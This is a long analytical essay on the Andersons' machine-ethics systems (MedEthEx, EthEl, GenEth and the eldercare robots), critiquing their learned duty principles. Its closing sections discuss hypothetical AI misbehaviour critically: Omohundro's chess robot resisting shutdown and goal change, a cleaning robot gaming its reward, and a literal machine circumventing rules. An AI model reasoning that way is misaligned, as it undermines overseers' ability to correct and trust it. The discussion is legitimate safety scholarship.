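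One of these two cases bears on Anderson and colleagues' claim that the learned principle supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. A rival rule that treats harm and benefit as equals also fits every training case. It counts "some" as one point and "severe" or "significant" as two, and it recommends trying again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the points add up to at least two. Of the 18 cases, the two rules differ only in this one, where the treatment would prevent some harm and bring no benefit.

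For example, a false rumour might lead a patient to refuse a dressing that would prevent a minor infection. Under the rival rule the nurse would accept his refusal, while under the learned rule she would try again to change his mind. The program's support for Ross therefore depends on a case that it filled in itself. The ethicists' later agreement is better evidence for Ross than the learning is.

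### Was it a new principle?

A hospital could print the 18 answers on a card instead of using the program. The Andersons reply that the program also found a general principle, which the card does not contain. In Philosophy Now, they say the principle was implicit in ethicists' judgements but that, as far as they know, nobody had stated it before. They offer it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles in ethics.

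Much of the principle is familiar. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the autonomy clause restates a right patients already have in law. The idea that a doubtful refusal deserves more scrutiny when more is at stake resembles Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale. The exact threshold may be new, since any harm is enough to meet it but a loss of benefit must be significant. This is a real but small addition, and it depends on a scale with only three levels. On a finer scale, the ethicists would have to decide again how much benefit counts as significant.

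The Andersons also reply that a principle can be used to explain the machine's decisions. They argue that an exhaustive list of answers becomes impractical when a machine has many possible actions, whereas a rule stays short because it depends on only a few ethically relevant features. The machine can also identify the clause behind a decision and the training case behind the clause. If a doctor asked why she should press a patient who refuses surgery because he is depressed, MedEthEx could cite the benefit clause, with the facial growth case as a precedent. This is more informative than an entry on a card, but the explanation would assume that the refusal is not fully autonomous, which is probably what the doctor was unsure about.

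There is also a mathematical argument for rules of this form. Anderson and Anderson later said that they had proved formally that fixed weights for the duties would not be enough. Two of the training cases are enough to show it. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

- In the religious refusal, accepting is right, so 3a > 4n + 4b.
- In the cancer case, trying again is right, so 2n + 2b > 2a, and therefore 4n + 4b > 4a.

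Together these give 3a > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. Respecting a patient's autonomy would then count against an action, which is absurd.

However, the proof rules out weights only for the Andersons' scale. On that scale, accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores just one point more than accepting a doubtful one, which is too little to outweigh a death. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 5 for nonmaleficence, 3 for beneficence and 4 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 answers.

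Meier and colleagues built METHAD, an adviser for many kinds of clinical dilemma. The only earlier attempt they knew of was MedEthEx, which they say never got beyond an early prototype. METHAD takes up to twenty facts about a case, passes them through a network of weighted connections, and produces a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The team trained the network on two thirds of 69 cases from the literature and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the ethicists on 75% of the test cases.

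METHAD did worst on the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. When fully competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, its score for treating them anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. It had learned from other cases that large benefits with few side effects favour treatment. The researchers reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx can't make this mistake, because under the autonomy clause no amount of benefit outweighs a fully autonomous refusal. But METHAD also scored dilemmas about children, abortion and futile treatment that MedEthEx could not represent.

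The autonomy clause also weakens an objection from Hooker and Kim. They imagine a company that has a manager jailed on false testimony to raise its share price. They argue that if ten thousand shareholders benefit, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to rule out jailing her, although −2 would be enough for a single shareholder. This would be true of a system that added up its scores, but MedEthEx compares each difference with a minimum, so if jailing her counts as a serious violation, the number of shareholders makes no difference.

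Outside the 18 cases, the learned rule is less reliable. Suppose two tablets are equally safe and the patient is equally willing to take either, but one would make him somewhat more comfortable. The benefit difference is 2 for the better tablet and −2 for the worse one. Both values satisfy the low-stakes clause, so each tablet counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues call this clause "somewhat speculative". They planned to test whether the rule worked in other dilemmas with the same three duties, and soon reused it in EthEl, their system for medication reminders.

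### The judgement behind the answers

The user makes the most difficult decisions before MedEthEx applies its rule. The patient who refuses out of irrational fear and the patient who refuses on religious grounds are refusing the same drug and face the same danger of death. The advice differs only because the user classifies the first refusal as less than fully autonomous and the second as fully autonomous. Most people would probably agree about these two patients, but a patient who converted last month, or whose religious objection became firmer after a relative died in hospital, is harder to classify.

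The interface can break the question into smaller ones, one for each condition in the team's definition of full autonomy, but someone still has to make judgments such as whether a fear is irrational. In the facial growth case, the doctor is convinced that depression explains the refusal, while the patient regards being an outcast as his lot in life. If the doctor took that to be his settled view of how to live, she would classify the refusal as fully autonomous, and MedEthEx would advise her to accept it instead of trying again to change his mind.

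Stanford's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on Buchanan and Brock's book, describes the same difficulty. When a patient's choice seems bad for him, it can be hard to tell whether he misunderstands the issues or ranks his values differently. An assessor can err by failing to protect him from a poor decision or by taking the decision away when he is capable of making it, and different assessors lean towards different errors. Two conscientious nurses could therefore enter different answers for the same patient and receive opposite advice, each with a clear justification.

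Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale sets a higher standard of competence when a patient's choice risks more harm. MedEthEx assumes the patient is competent, but competence and full autonomy both depend on how well he understands his choice. A health worker who applied the scale to autonomy would demand better understanding from a patient who might die than from one who might get a rash. The level of harm would then influence the advice twice, through the harm score and through her answer about autonomy, although the table of 18 cases treats the two as independent.

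Harm and benefit are also hard to score. Anderson and colleagues count the cancer patient's earlier death as some harm, and his lost chance of a somewhat longer life as some lost benefit. These seem to be the same few months. If the user counted them only as a lost benefit, the case would have the same scores as the rumour case, and the health worker should accept his refusal, whereas if she counted them only as harm, the health worker should try again. In the rumour case, the team also scores relief from symptoms purely as a benefit. A user who counted needless discomfort as a harm would get the opposite advice.

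Separate rules for harm and benefit therefore require the user to distinguish the two consistently, and the program cannot check whether she has. METHAD's users make similar judgements when they rate the patient's capacity to decide on a four-level scale and estimate how likely the treatment is to help. METHAD considers more facts than MedEthEx, including this likelihood, but depends just as much on what people enter. A language model, by contrast, accepts a description in ordinary words and does the classifying itself, which saves the user work but makes the step easier to overlook.

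The Andersons' own test of GenEth gives some evidence that people classify cases differently. It covered dilemmas about medication reminders, treatment refusal, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The five ethicists, who included the project's own, disagreed with the program most about treatment refusal, although a majority agreed with it on every question. The Andersons comment that people are less likely to want a machine to work in such a sensitive domain. They also expected more agreement if they reworded the questions to emphasize the ethical features. If they were right about that, at least some of the disagreement was about how much harm, benefit or autonomy each story contained, which users of MedEthEx also have to judge.

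## EthEl and the medication-reminder robots

Unlike MedEthEx, which gives advice that a health worker can ignore, EthEl acts on its own conclusions. It decides when to remind a patient to take a medication and when to tell the overseer if the patient doesn't take it. The Andersons described it as a prototype in 2007, and by 2010 they had put its principle into a small walking robot.

### Five inputs and a clock

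Before EthEl starts work, the overseer, typically a doctor, enters five facts about the medication. Anderson and Anderson list them in *Robot Be Good*:

- the time at which the patient should take it;
- the maximum harm that could occur if he doesn't;
- the number of hours until that maximum harm would occur;
- the maximum good he could expect from taking it;
- the number of hours until he would lose that good.

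The overseer enters amounts as rough levels, such as none, some or considerable. The system uses these entries to work out how fast the duty scores should change. As the hours pass after a missed dose, reminding scores higher on nonmaleficence and beneficence, and not reminding scores lower by the same amount. Respect for autonomy counts against reminding. EthEl issues a reminder once the decision principle makes reminding preferable to not reminding. If the patient ignores it, the scores for notifying start to change in the same way, and EthEl contacts the overseer when notifying becomes preferable to not notifying.

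The Andersons wanted the system to intrude in proportion to what is at stake. EthEl should speak up early if a missed dose could do serious harm within two hours, but hold back if the drug only makes the patient a little more comfortable. This improves on an ordinary alarm, which treats the two drugs alike.

EthEl weighs the duties that the Andersons found missing from earlier reminder systems, but none of its five inputs describes the patient. The scores change only as time passes or when the patient fails to respond, so a man who is asleep, a man who is eating lunch and a man who has thought about the drug and decided against it all get the same reminders at the same times.

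### Notifying as a way of trying again

The Andersons reused the principle that MedEthEx had learned rather than training EthEl on new cases, because they considered the two dilemmas analogous. Both involve nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Notifying the overseer in EthEl corresponds to trying again to change the patient's mind in MedEthEx, and not notifying corresponds to accepting the patient's refusal.

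For MedEthEx's rule to work in EthEl, not notifying anyone of a refusal must score +1 for autonomy. In MedEthEx, trying again scores −1, and accepting a refusal scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous or +1 if it isn't. EthEl has no input that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal, so it has to treat them alike. If not notifying always scored +2, its autonomy score would always be 3 higher than that of notifying, which is enough to satisfy the rule's autonomy clause, and EthEl would never contact anyone. Scoring it +1 amounts to assuming that no refusal is fully autonomous.

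### One tablet, hour by hour

The Andersons described the hourly change in a score only as a function of the maximum effect and the number of hours it takes to reach that maximum. The following example uses invented figures and the simplest such function, which divides the maximum effect by the number of hours.

A resident is due to take a tablet for Parkinson's disease at 8:00. If she misses it, she will stiffen and may fall. Over the next five hours, she will suffer considerable harm (2 points) and lose some benefit (1 point). On nonmaleficence, the score for reminding rises by 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 an hour and the score for not reminding falls by 0.4, so the difference between them, ΔN, grows by 0.8 an hour. The difference for beneficence, ΔB, grows by 0.4 an hour, and the autonomy difference stays at −2.

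Under MedEthEx's rule, reminding becomes preferable when ΔN reaches 1 or ΔB reaches 3. The example also assumes that EthEl checks the scores once an hour and that the scores for notifying start at zero when the resident first ignores a reminder.

| Time | Reminding: ΔN and ΔB | Notifying: ΔN and ΔB | What EthEl does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0 and 0 | not yet relevant | Waits |
| 9:00 | 0.8 and 0.4 | not yet relevant | Waits |
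| 10:00 | 1.6 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 | Reminds her, and she ignores it |
| 11:00 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | Reminds her again, and she ignores it |
| 12:00 | 3.2 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 0.8 | Notifies the overseer |

EthEl notifies the overseer an hour before the harm reaches its maximum, which seems reasonable, but the timing depends heavily on details that no ethicist judged. If the scores for notifying continued from the scores for reminding instead of starting at zero, EthEl would contact the overseer at 10:00, as soon as the resident ignored the first reminder.

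The harm clause's minimum of 1 also matters, because raising it to 2 would delay the first reminder until 11:00. In MedEthEx the same change would have made no difference, because ΔN can only be 0, ±2 or ±4. The learning program stopped at 1 because that was enough to exclude the wrong answers. When scores change by fractions, this incidental minimum determines how long a patient waits, unless the program rounds its scores, in which case the rounding determines the wait.

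The robot would never remind a patient to take a drug that prevents no harm and brings only some benefit, because the drug's ΔB cannot exceed 2. This agrees with the ethicists' verdict on the patient who refused a drug because of a rumour. But a doctor who had prescribed such a drug and set up the robot to give reminders might be surprised that it gave none.

In their paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson call time and probability "meta-features" because they affect the values of ethical features without being ethical features themselves. They say other parts of the system should handle these, which keeps the principle simple. But most of what a patient experiences from a reminder system is when and how often it speaks, and in EthEl, calculations outside the principle determine much of that.

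### A competent patient who refuses on principle

The case of a religious patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic shows how much the analogy between the two dilemmas leaves out. MedEthEx advises accepting his refusal once the user has classified it as fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues defend this advice by arguing that a patient should control what happens to his own body.

Suppose the same man is in EthEl's care. The doctor rates both the harm and the benefit as considerable and enters the hours for each, but has nowhere to enter the man's beliefs. EthEl reminds him, he refuses, and EthEl eventually reports him to the overseer.

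The principle that Anderson and Anderson published in 2010 requires a care robot to challenge a patient's decision whenever not challenging it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Their earlier rule for MedEthEx applied only if the patient's decision was also not fully autonomous. The 2010 version drops this condition, although the article assumes that the patient is a competent adult.

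A magazine article has to simplify, so the omission might mean little. But GenEth later learned a rule for the same dilemma, which Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print in full. It omits the condition as well:

| Clause | MedEthEx's rule | GenEth's rule for notifying the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | ΔA ≥ 3 | No such clause |
| Low stakes | ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1 | The same |
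| Harm | ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2 | ΔN ≥ 1 |
| Benefit | ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2 | ΔB ≥ 3 |

In GenEth's version, respect for autonomy runs only from −1 to +1, so the difference between two actions must lie between −2 and +2. The autonomy clause requires a difference of 3, so it could never apply. The autonomy minimums in the harm and benefit clauses exclude nothing, because the difference can't fall below −2. The new rule is exactly what remains of MedEthEx's rule when every fully autonomous refusal is removed. Under it, any harm justifies notifying the overseer, however clearly the patient has thought the matter through.

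The Andersons could give two good replies. First, the robot does not force anyone to take a drug, and the overseer who receives its message can ask the patient for his reasons and accept them. Second, a man with long-standing objections to medication would probably have refused the prescription, so nobody would have set the robot to remind him.

The second reply doesn't cover people who change their minds. A man might take a heart drug for a year and then decide, knowing the risk, that its side effects are not worth it. EthEl would report him for every missed dose until the overseer changed its settings. He is competent and his decision may be fully autonomous, but EthEl would treat him as MedEthEx treats a patient with an irrational fear.

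It is also doubtful that notifying someone is morally equivalent to trying again. A notification brings in another person, who may have some power over the patient, while a second attempt at persuasion continues a conversation with someone he has already answered. Hooker and Kim nevertheless argue that notifying the overseer does not in itself violate autonomy, because it doesn't stop the patient from carrying out any of his plans. He may prefer that the overseer not know, but they don't count this preference as a plan. They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the Andersons' view and found only expert opinion.

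Hooker and Kim add that the robot could violate the patient's autonomy if the message led an institution to withdraw privileges he planned to use. Even then, it would respect his autonomy if he had given informed consent to the policy when he moved in. Hooker and Kim want staff to discuss the policy with him rather than hand him a pile of papers, and they say he must have a realistic alternative to agreeing.

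Their proposal would in effect give EthEl a sixth input, recording whether the patient has agreed to let it report him. This would help the religious patient more than any adjustment to the harm scores, because he could withhold consent in advance. But Hooker and Kim's notion of autonomy largely leaves out privacy. Telling a doctor or a daughter that a man has skipped his tablets discloses something about him, even if it disrupts none of his plans.

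### The principle in a walking robot

For the 2010 demonstration, the Andersons used Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. The University of Connecticut's news site, UConn Today, described it as toddler-sized. According to the robotics news site AZoRobotics, it could walk on tabletops and grasp objects such as pill bottles.

Anderson and Anderson report that Nao could find a patient who needed a reminder, walk over, bring the medication, talk in ordinary language and email the overseer. Its ethical choices were limited to whether and when to remind the patient again, and whether to accept that he would not take the medication or notify the overseer. The principle it followed had been learned while the software was being designed and was built into its program.

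The demonstration showed that an explicit principle could control a physical machine as well as produce text on a screen. But the robot's body made no difference to the reasoning, since a phone could take the same five inputs, make the same comparisons and send the same email. The principle scores both the robot's and the phone's prompts as reminders, although a patient might well find it harder to refuse a robot that walks up holding a bottle than a phone that beeps.

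The Andersons also imagined a more capable robot. In their scenario, a resident is busy talking when the robot reminds him to take a medication that would make him more comfortable. He says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs the small benefit at stake. The situation is more serious when the robot returns, because a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the dose. He ignores the second reminder. The robot explains why it cannot accept another postponement and, when he still doesn't respond, goes to tell a nurse.

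This is considerate behaviour, and better than an alarm or the lecture in the 2008 video. The case is also an easy one, because the resident is distracted but never refuses the drug, and he would presumably be glad to avoid the pain. It would be a harder test if he had said he preferred the pain to feeling drowsy while his friends were visiting.

### GenEth and the learning of duties

In MedEthEx and EthEl, the team chose the duties and the range of scores before any learning began. Anderson and Anderson regarded the Nao work as preliminary to GenEth, a program that builds up the duties and their ranges as it learns the rule, with no prior assumptions about which duties matter in a given field.

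An ethicist using GenEth names a dilemma and two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time. For each case, she lists the ethically relevant features, such as harm or benefit, states how strongly each is present or absent, and says which action is right. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise it if the reverse is true. It then searches for a rule by raising minimums, as in the MedEthEx example.

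GenEth gains new duties and finer scales when an ethicist's judgments contradict each other. Suppose she tells it that a robot should notify the overseer when a resident refuses a tablet that would prevent some harm. She then enters a case with the same scores, in which the resident has asked the staff to keep his medical affairs private, and says that the robot should not notify anyone. GenEth detects a conflict, because an action can't be right in one case and wrong in another if the two are ethically identical. If the ethicist stands by both answers, she has to distinguish the cases, either by adding a feature, here privacy, or by recording that an existing feature is present to a greater degree in one of them.

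Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with a car that can take control from its driver. In their opening case, the driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane, and the car should leave him in control. In the next, he drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. These cases need only three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. A case in which a driver speeds towards a hospital with a passenger requires two more, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In a later case, a driver meets a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, so the scores for collisions and harm have to range from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. After six cases, GenEth had a rule with five clauses.

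"Learning duties" overstates what GenEth does. The ethicist names every feature and specifies the degree to which it is present. GenEth works out whether to maximise or minimise each feature and detects when the existing features can't account for the ethicist's answers. This is useful because people often overlook inconsistencies in their own judgements, but GenEth can't learn a duty from a consideration that no case raises.

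In the rule for medication reminders, for example, GenEth ended up with two degrees of benefit but only one of harm. A missed hay-fever tablet that leaves someone miserable can therefore receive the same harm score as a missed heart drug that may kill him. There was no need to distinguish them, because any harm was already enough to justify notifying the overseer.

The narrow range for autonomy probably has a similar origin. If an ethicist had entered the religious refusal as a reminder case and answered "do not notify", her answer would have contradicted the clause under which any harm justifies notification. She would have had to widen the autonomy scale or add a feature, and the new rule could have protected such patients. It is a strength of the method that one such case would be enough to expose the flaw, but someone has to think of the case first.

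### Six actions and seven duties

The Andersons' later robot does more than give reminders. They built it with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, again using a Nao. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe six actions:

- charge its battery;
- remind a patient to take medication;
- engage with a patient;
- warn a patient who does not comply;
- notify the overseer;
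- seek a task, by looking for some way to be useful.

The robot assesses its situation using ten perceptions. Two concern its battery (low battery and fully charged), and four concern medication or contact with the patient (medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication and engaged). The others are persistent immobility, no interaction, warned and ignored warning. The robot uses these perceptions to fill in a table that scores each action on seven duties. It then ranks the actions using its principle and carries out the top one. The designers wrote the list of actions in advance, and the robot's other software turns the chosen action into movements and speech.

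The slides by Anderson and colleagues give the scores for one moment, at which the robot chooses to remind. Every action scores zero on three of the duties, which are to minimise harm, to minimise non-interaction and to prevent immobility. The scores on the other four are:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
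| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Reminding the patient and seeking a task score the same on all but two of the seven duties. Reminding scores 1 on honouring commitments and −1 on maximising good, while seeking a task scores −1 and 1, so each action leads by 2 on one duty. Since the robot reminds the patient, its principle must rank keeping a commitment above doing an equal amount of good, at least in this situation.

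Adding up each action's scores would not have settled which action to choose, because charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1 and the other three total less. The learned principle breaks this three-way tie.

EthEl reminded patients because a missed dose would cause harm or lose a benefit. In the later system, reminding scores zero on harm and −1 on doing good, and its only advantage is that it honours a commitment. The new duty addresses one of Michael Anderson's criticisms in *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium on AI*, that a robot which makes promises needs some way to weigh them. Reminding also scores zero on autonomy, although EthEl was supposed to hold back because reminders intrude. Warning scores −1 and notifying the doctor scores −2. This ordering seems sensible, and it fits ordinary opinion better than treating a reminder and a report to the doctor as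 the same kind of intrusion.

Rules of this form don't guarantee a consistent order of preference among several actions, although Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can provide one. Under GenEth's rule for notifying the overseer, for instance, an action is preferable to another if it is one point better on harm or three points better on benefit. If one action has the first advantage and the other has the second, each is preferable to the other. This can't happen when the choice is whether to notify, because harm and benefit both favour notifying. It could happen if a robot had to choose between easing one resident's slight pain and doing a great deal of good for another. An ethicist would then have to supply a further case to resolve the conflict.

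*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presents the system in both a simulated and a physical robot. This is a considerable advance on the 2010 demonstration because one principle governs the robot's whole routine, including when it charges itself. The table's accuracy still depends on people's judgements, since they determine the scores for how much each action satisfies each duty in each situation.

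### The Ethical Turing Test

To check what GenEth had learned, the Andersons adapted Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues had suggested a moral version, in which a judge compares descriptions of how a person and a machine behaved and says which behaved less morally. The Andersons thought this standard was too low because people often behave badly, so their Ethical Turing Test compares the machine's answers with those of ethicists.

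Anderson and Anderson asked the five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about treatment refusal, medication reminders and two other subjects. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had trained on, and the rest were new. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched GenEth's. The 17 answers that differed were spread over 11 questions, and all five ethicists agreed with GenEth on the other 17 questions.

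The project's own ethicist agreed with the system every time. The others agreed on 89%, 89%, 86% and 75% of the questions. Leaving out the project's ethicist lowers overall agreement to 95 of 112, or about 85%, which is still well above the 50% expected from random choices between two actions.

GenEth's rules reproduce the answers to their training cases by design, so on the training questions the other four ethicists were judging answers that the project had supplied. Their agreement supports the Andersons' claim that ethicists share these views. Only the new questions, about 11 across four subjects, test whether the rules extend correctly to other cases. Two of them concerned assisted driving, one about mild speeding and one about a driver who starts to brake for a bale of hay.

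Agreement between ethicists is also weaker evidence if their intuitions are unreliable. Hooker and Kim cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's judgements, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better than others. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite about ethicists examined whether they act on their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound, so it supports the argument only indirectly. The experiments are more troubling for the test, given the Andersons' suggestion that rewording the questions would raise agreement. Rewording might remove misunderstandings, but it might also lead the ethicists to the expected answer.

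The Andersons had earlier said that a test of this kind should also compare the machine's principles with the ethicists' reasons, but the multiple-choice test compared only answers. An ethicist might agree that a robot should notify the overseer because the patient is confused, while the robot's rule would have it do so even if the patient were clear-headed. The test would not reveal this difference unless it included a case with a clear-headed patient.

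The test also took the description of each situation as given, so it did not examine whether a robot could tell a refusal from a delay or whether the overseer had entered the right level of harm. Because it scored each subject separately, it could not reveal inconsistencies between subjects. GenEth's rule for medication reminders would have the robot challenge the religious patient, while MedEthEx's rule for treatment refusal would have the health worker accept his decision. Asking the ethicists about his case both as a medication reminder and as a treatment refusal would have shown whether they thought the difference was justified.

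## The assumption that a machine's abilities stay fixed

The Ethical Turing Test examined rules that GenEth had already finished learning. A care home can use the results to predict how a robot will behave only if the robot keeps the same rules and abilities after the test. All the Andersons' systems depend on the assumption that what a machine can do, and how well, does not change after people have designed its ethics.

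The assumption combines three claims:

- Learning ends before use.
- The range of things the machine can do does not grow.
- The machine does not find ways of scoring well that its designers failed to foresee.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Dictation software that adapts to its owner's accent learns during use, but it still only turns speech into text. A care robot whose maker sends it new software for opening doors gains an ability without having learned anything in the home. For the third claim, suppose engineers train a cleaning robot in a simulator and reward it for every minute in which its camera detects no dirt. The robot may learn to face a clean wall. If the engineers then freeze its software and sell it, it will keep facing the wall even though it learns nothing more and gains no abilities.

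### Which systems made which claim

Anderson and Anderson made the first claim openly in 2010, writing that the learning stage "takes place at the time of software design" and that the resulting principle then goes into the robot's program. This was a sensible precaution, since people can inspect a finished principle and rely on it to stay the same. An ethicist could still add a case and have the learning program revise the principle, but the robot's interactions with a patient would not change it. The robot would know no more about a patient after a year of daily reminders than it did on the first day.

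Marcello Guarini, who trained neural networks on moral cases, argued that building an agent that cannot question and revise its initial instruction assumes that its designers made no moral or engineering mistakes. The Andersons cited his argument approvingly in 2007 as a reason for using explicit principles, because people revise their views partly by consulting principles. In their own systems, however, the ethicist does the revising, which addresses Guarini's point only if somebody notices the mistake and tells her.

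The Andersons changed their position on the second claim. In 2010 they expected a more capable robot to need a more complicated principle, which people would presumably develop for it. A robot's abilities could grow, but only through redesign. In 2014 they considered "self-modifying autonomous systems", which can change the set of actions available to them. They warned that the ethical issues such systems raise would probably "elude simple, static solutions" and exceed the designers' grasp.

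The Andersons' remedy was again an explicit principle drawn from a consensus of ethicists. Because the principle compares duty scores, it can rank an action that did not exist when the ethicists judged their cases. If a robot acquired the ability to dim the lights, for example, it would need only scores for how far dimming them satisfies or violates each duty. But something has to supply those scores, and the same paper requires designers to identify the ethically significant actions in advance. The robot in its detailed scenario has a limited set of actions. The Andersons recognised that a machine's abilities might change, but they did not demonstrate a system that could cope if they did.

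The Andersons never argued for the third claim, because their systems gave them no reason to. EthEl compares reminding with not reminding, and their later robot ranks six actions. Neither receives a reward for its results or searches for better ways to get one. The Andersons came closest to the subject in 2007, when they discussed the fear that a machine might start out ethical and then turn unethical to secure advantages for itself.

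### The evolution argument

The Andersons suspected that people who have this fear are generalising from human beings. They answered it with an argument that draws on the philosopher Eric Dietrich:

1. Humans tend to favour themselves, even after learning ethical principles.
2. They may have inherited this tendency from ancestors who had to compete to survive.
3. Machines have no such ancestors.
4. Therefore, people can build machines that lack the tendency.

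This modest conclusion seems correct as far as it goes. EthEl gains nothing when a patient obeys it, and no programmer would have a reason to make it seek power. The Andersons also conceded that the argument might not satisfy everyone who worries about sharing the world with intelligent machines. But the fear was that a machine would change, and showing that people can build one without selfish motives does not show that it will never come to behave as if it had them.

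*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* draws the same contrast between the competitive motives that humans evolved and the motives that people can design for machines. Its less comforting conclusion is that society needs a broad political movement to regulate machines' motives. Evolution hasn't determined those motives, so designers can choose them and may choose badly.

Designers may also determine a machine's behaviour without meaning to. Natural selection preserved whatever left more descendants, without anyone intending the result. Training by reward similarly strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. Optimisation pressure is the tendency of a training or search process to favour whatever scores well, including behaviour its designers did not intend. The cleaning robot that faces the wall was under this pressure, although it had no rivals or ancestors. The worry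 can therefore remain even if the third premise of the evolution argument is true.

A machine may also have an unselfish reason to look after itself, because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. In the Andersons' 2014 scenario, the eldercare robot has a duty to maintain itself, which sends it back to its charger when its batteries run low. The Andersons wrote this duty in by hand, and their principle lets other duties override it. Critics of the evolution argument had in mind machines that would work out for themselves that they should maintain themselves, without anyone having set a limit.

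### Harmless goals and capable machines

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, used "drive" to mean a tendency that any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract it. He presented the argument at a conference in March 2008, after a talk on military robots. The speaker in that talk had joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

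Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it can predict what its actions will do to that total. It can then reason as follows:

- If someone switches it off, it will win no more games, so it should prevent this.
- With more computing power it would play better, so it should acquire some.
- One improvement to its software would help in every later game, so it should improve itself.
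- If someone changed its goal, it would win fewer games afterwards, so it should protect the goal.

None of these steps requires selfishness, fear or an evolutionary history. If Omohundro is right, a capable enough machine would improve its own abilities, so they would not stay fixed. He thought it hopeless to forbid such a machine to modify itself, because it would look for a way around the prohibition.

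Omohundro's claim that a machine would protect its own goals could help machine ethics, since a machine that followed a sound principle would try to keep it. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, quote an example about Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. But a machine would protect a faulty principle just as firmly. An ethicist could correct GenEth's rule for medication reminders by adding the case of a competent patient who refuses on principle, but the kind of machine Omohundro describes would have a reason to prevent that correction.

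Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting fuel without ending up better off. The Andersons' rules can produce similar conflicts, which the Andersons left to an ethicist to resolve. A self-improving machine might resolve them itself, making an ethical choice that no ethicist had judged.

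The argument depends on what kind of machine one imagines. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of it, concerns a rational system that maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the action with the best average result by its own measure of value. For such a system, more resources are useful for most goals. The argument does not establish that the machines people build will be like this, or how capable they must be before the drives appear.

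### Learned principles under greater strain

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply similar reasoning to ethical theories. They define a machine's intelligence as "optimization power", the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. They then imagine a very powerful genie that takes instructions literally. If someone tells it to minimise human suffering, it may painlessly kill everybody, since people who don't exist can't suffer.

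They also make two objections to having machines learn ethical principles from solved cases, which was the Andersons' method. The first is that a machine may learn the wrong principle because of a coincidence in its cases. They retell an old, possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on photographs it had not seen before, but somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

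This objection has limited force against MedEthEx. The Andersons' learning program did fill gaps with guesses, but ethicists could check its answers to all 18 possible cases. People could also read its rule, so they would easily have noticed if it depended on something irrelevant, such as the weather.

The second objection is more serious because a far more capable machine would create situations unlike any in its training. Even after all 18 cases had been solved and checked, the machine would be unprepared for situations that nobody had thought possible.

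Muehlhauser and Helm list Ross's prima facie duties, citing the Andersons' work, among the theories they lack space to examine, and they do not claim to have refuted the Andersons' theory. They invite readers to test the unexamined theories by imagining a very powerful machine applying them literally. EthEl, for example, has a duty to prevent the harm of missed doses. A very capable machine could satisfy this duty by persuading the doctor to cancel the prescription, which would leave no doses to miss. Respect for autonomy might not prevent this, since the patient may well welcome the cancellation.

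A designer could add a rule against interfering with prescriptions, but Muehlhauser and Helm expect such additions to fail. If the rule is outside the machine's goal, the machine has a reason to get around it, and if the rule is part of the goal, someone must define "interfering" precisely enough for a machine that takes every definition literally. Their pessimism follows fairly directly from making the machine in their example so powerful and literal. A less powerful or less literal machine might be easier to constrain.

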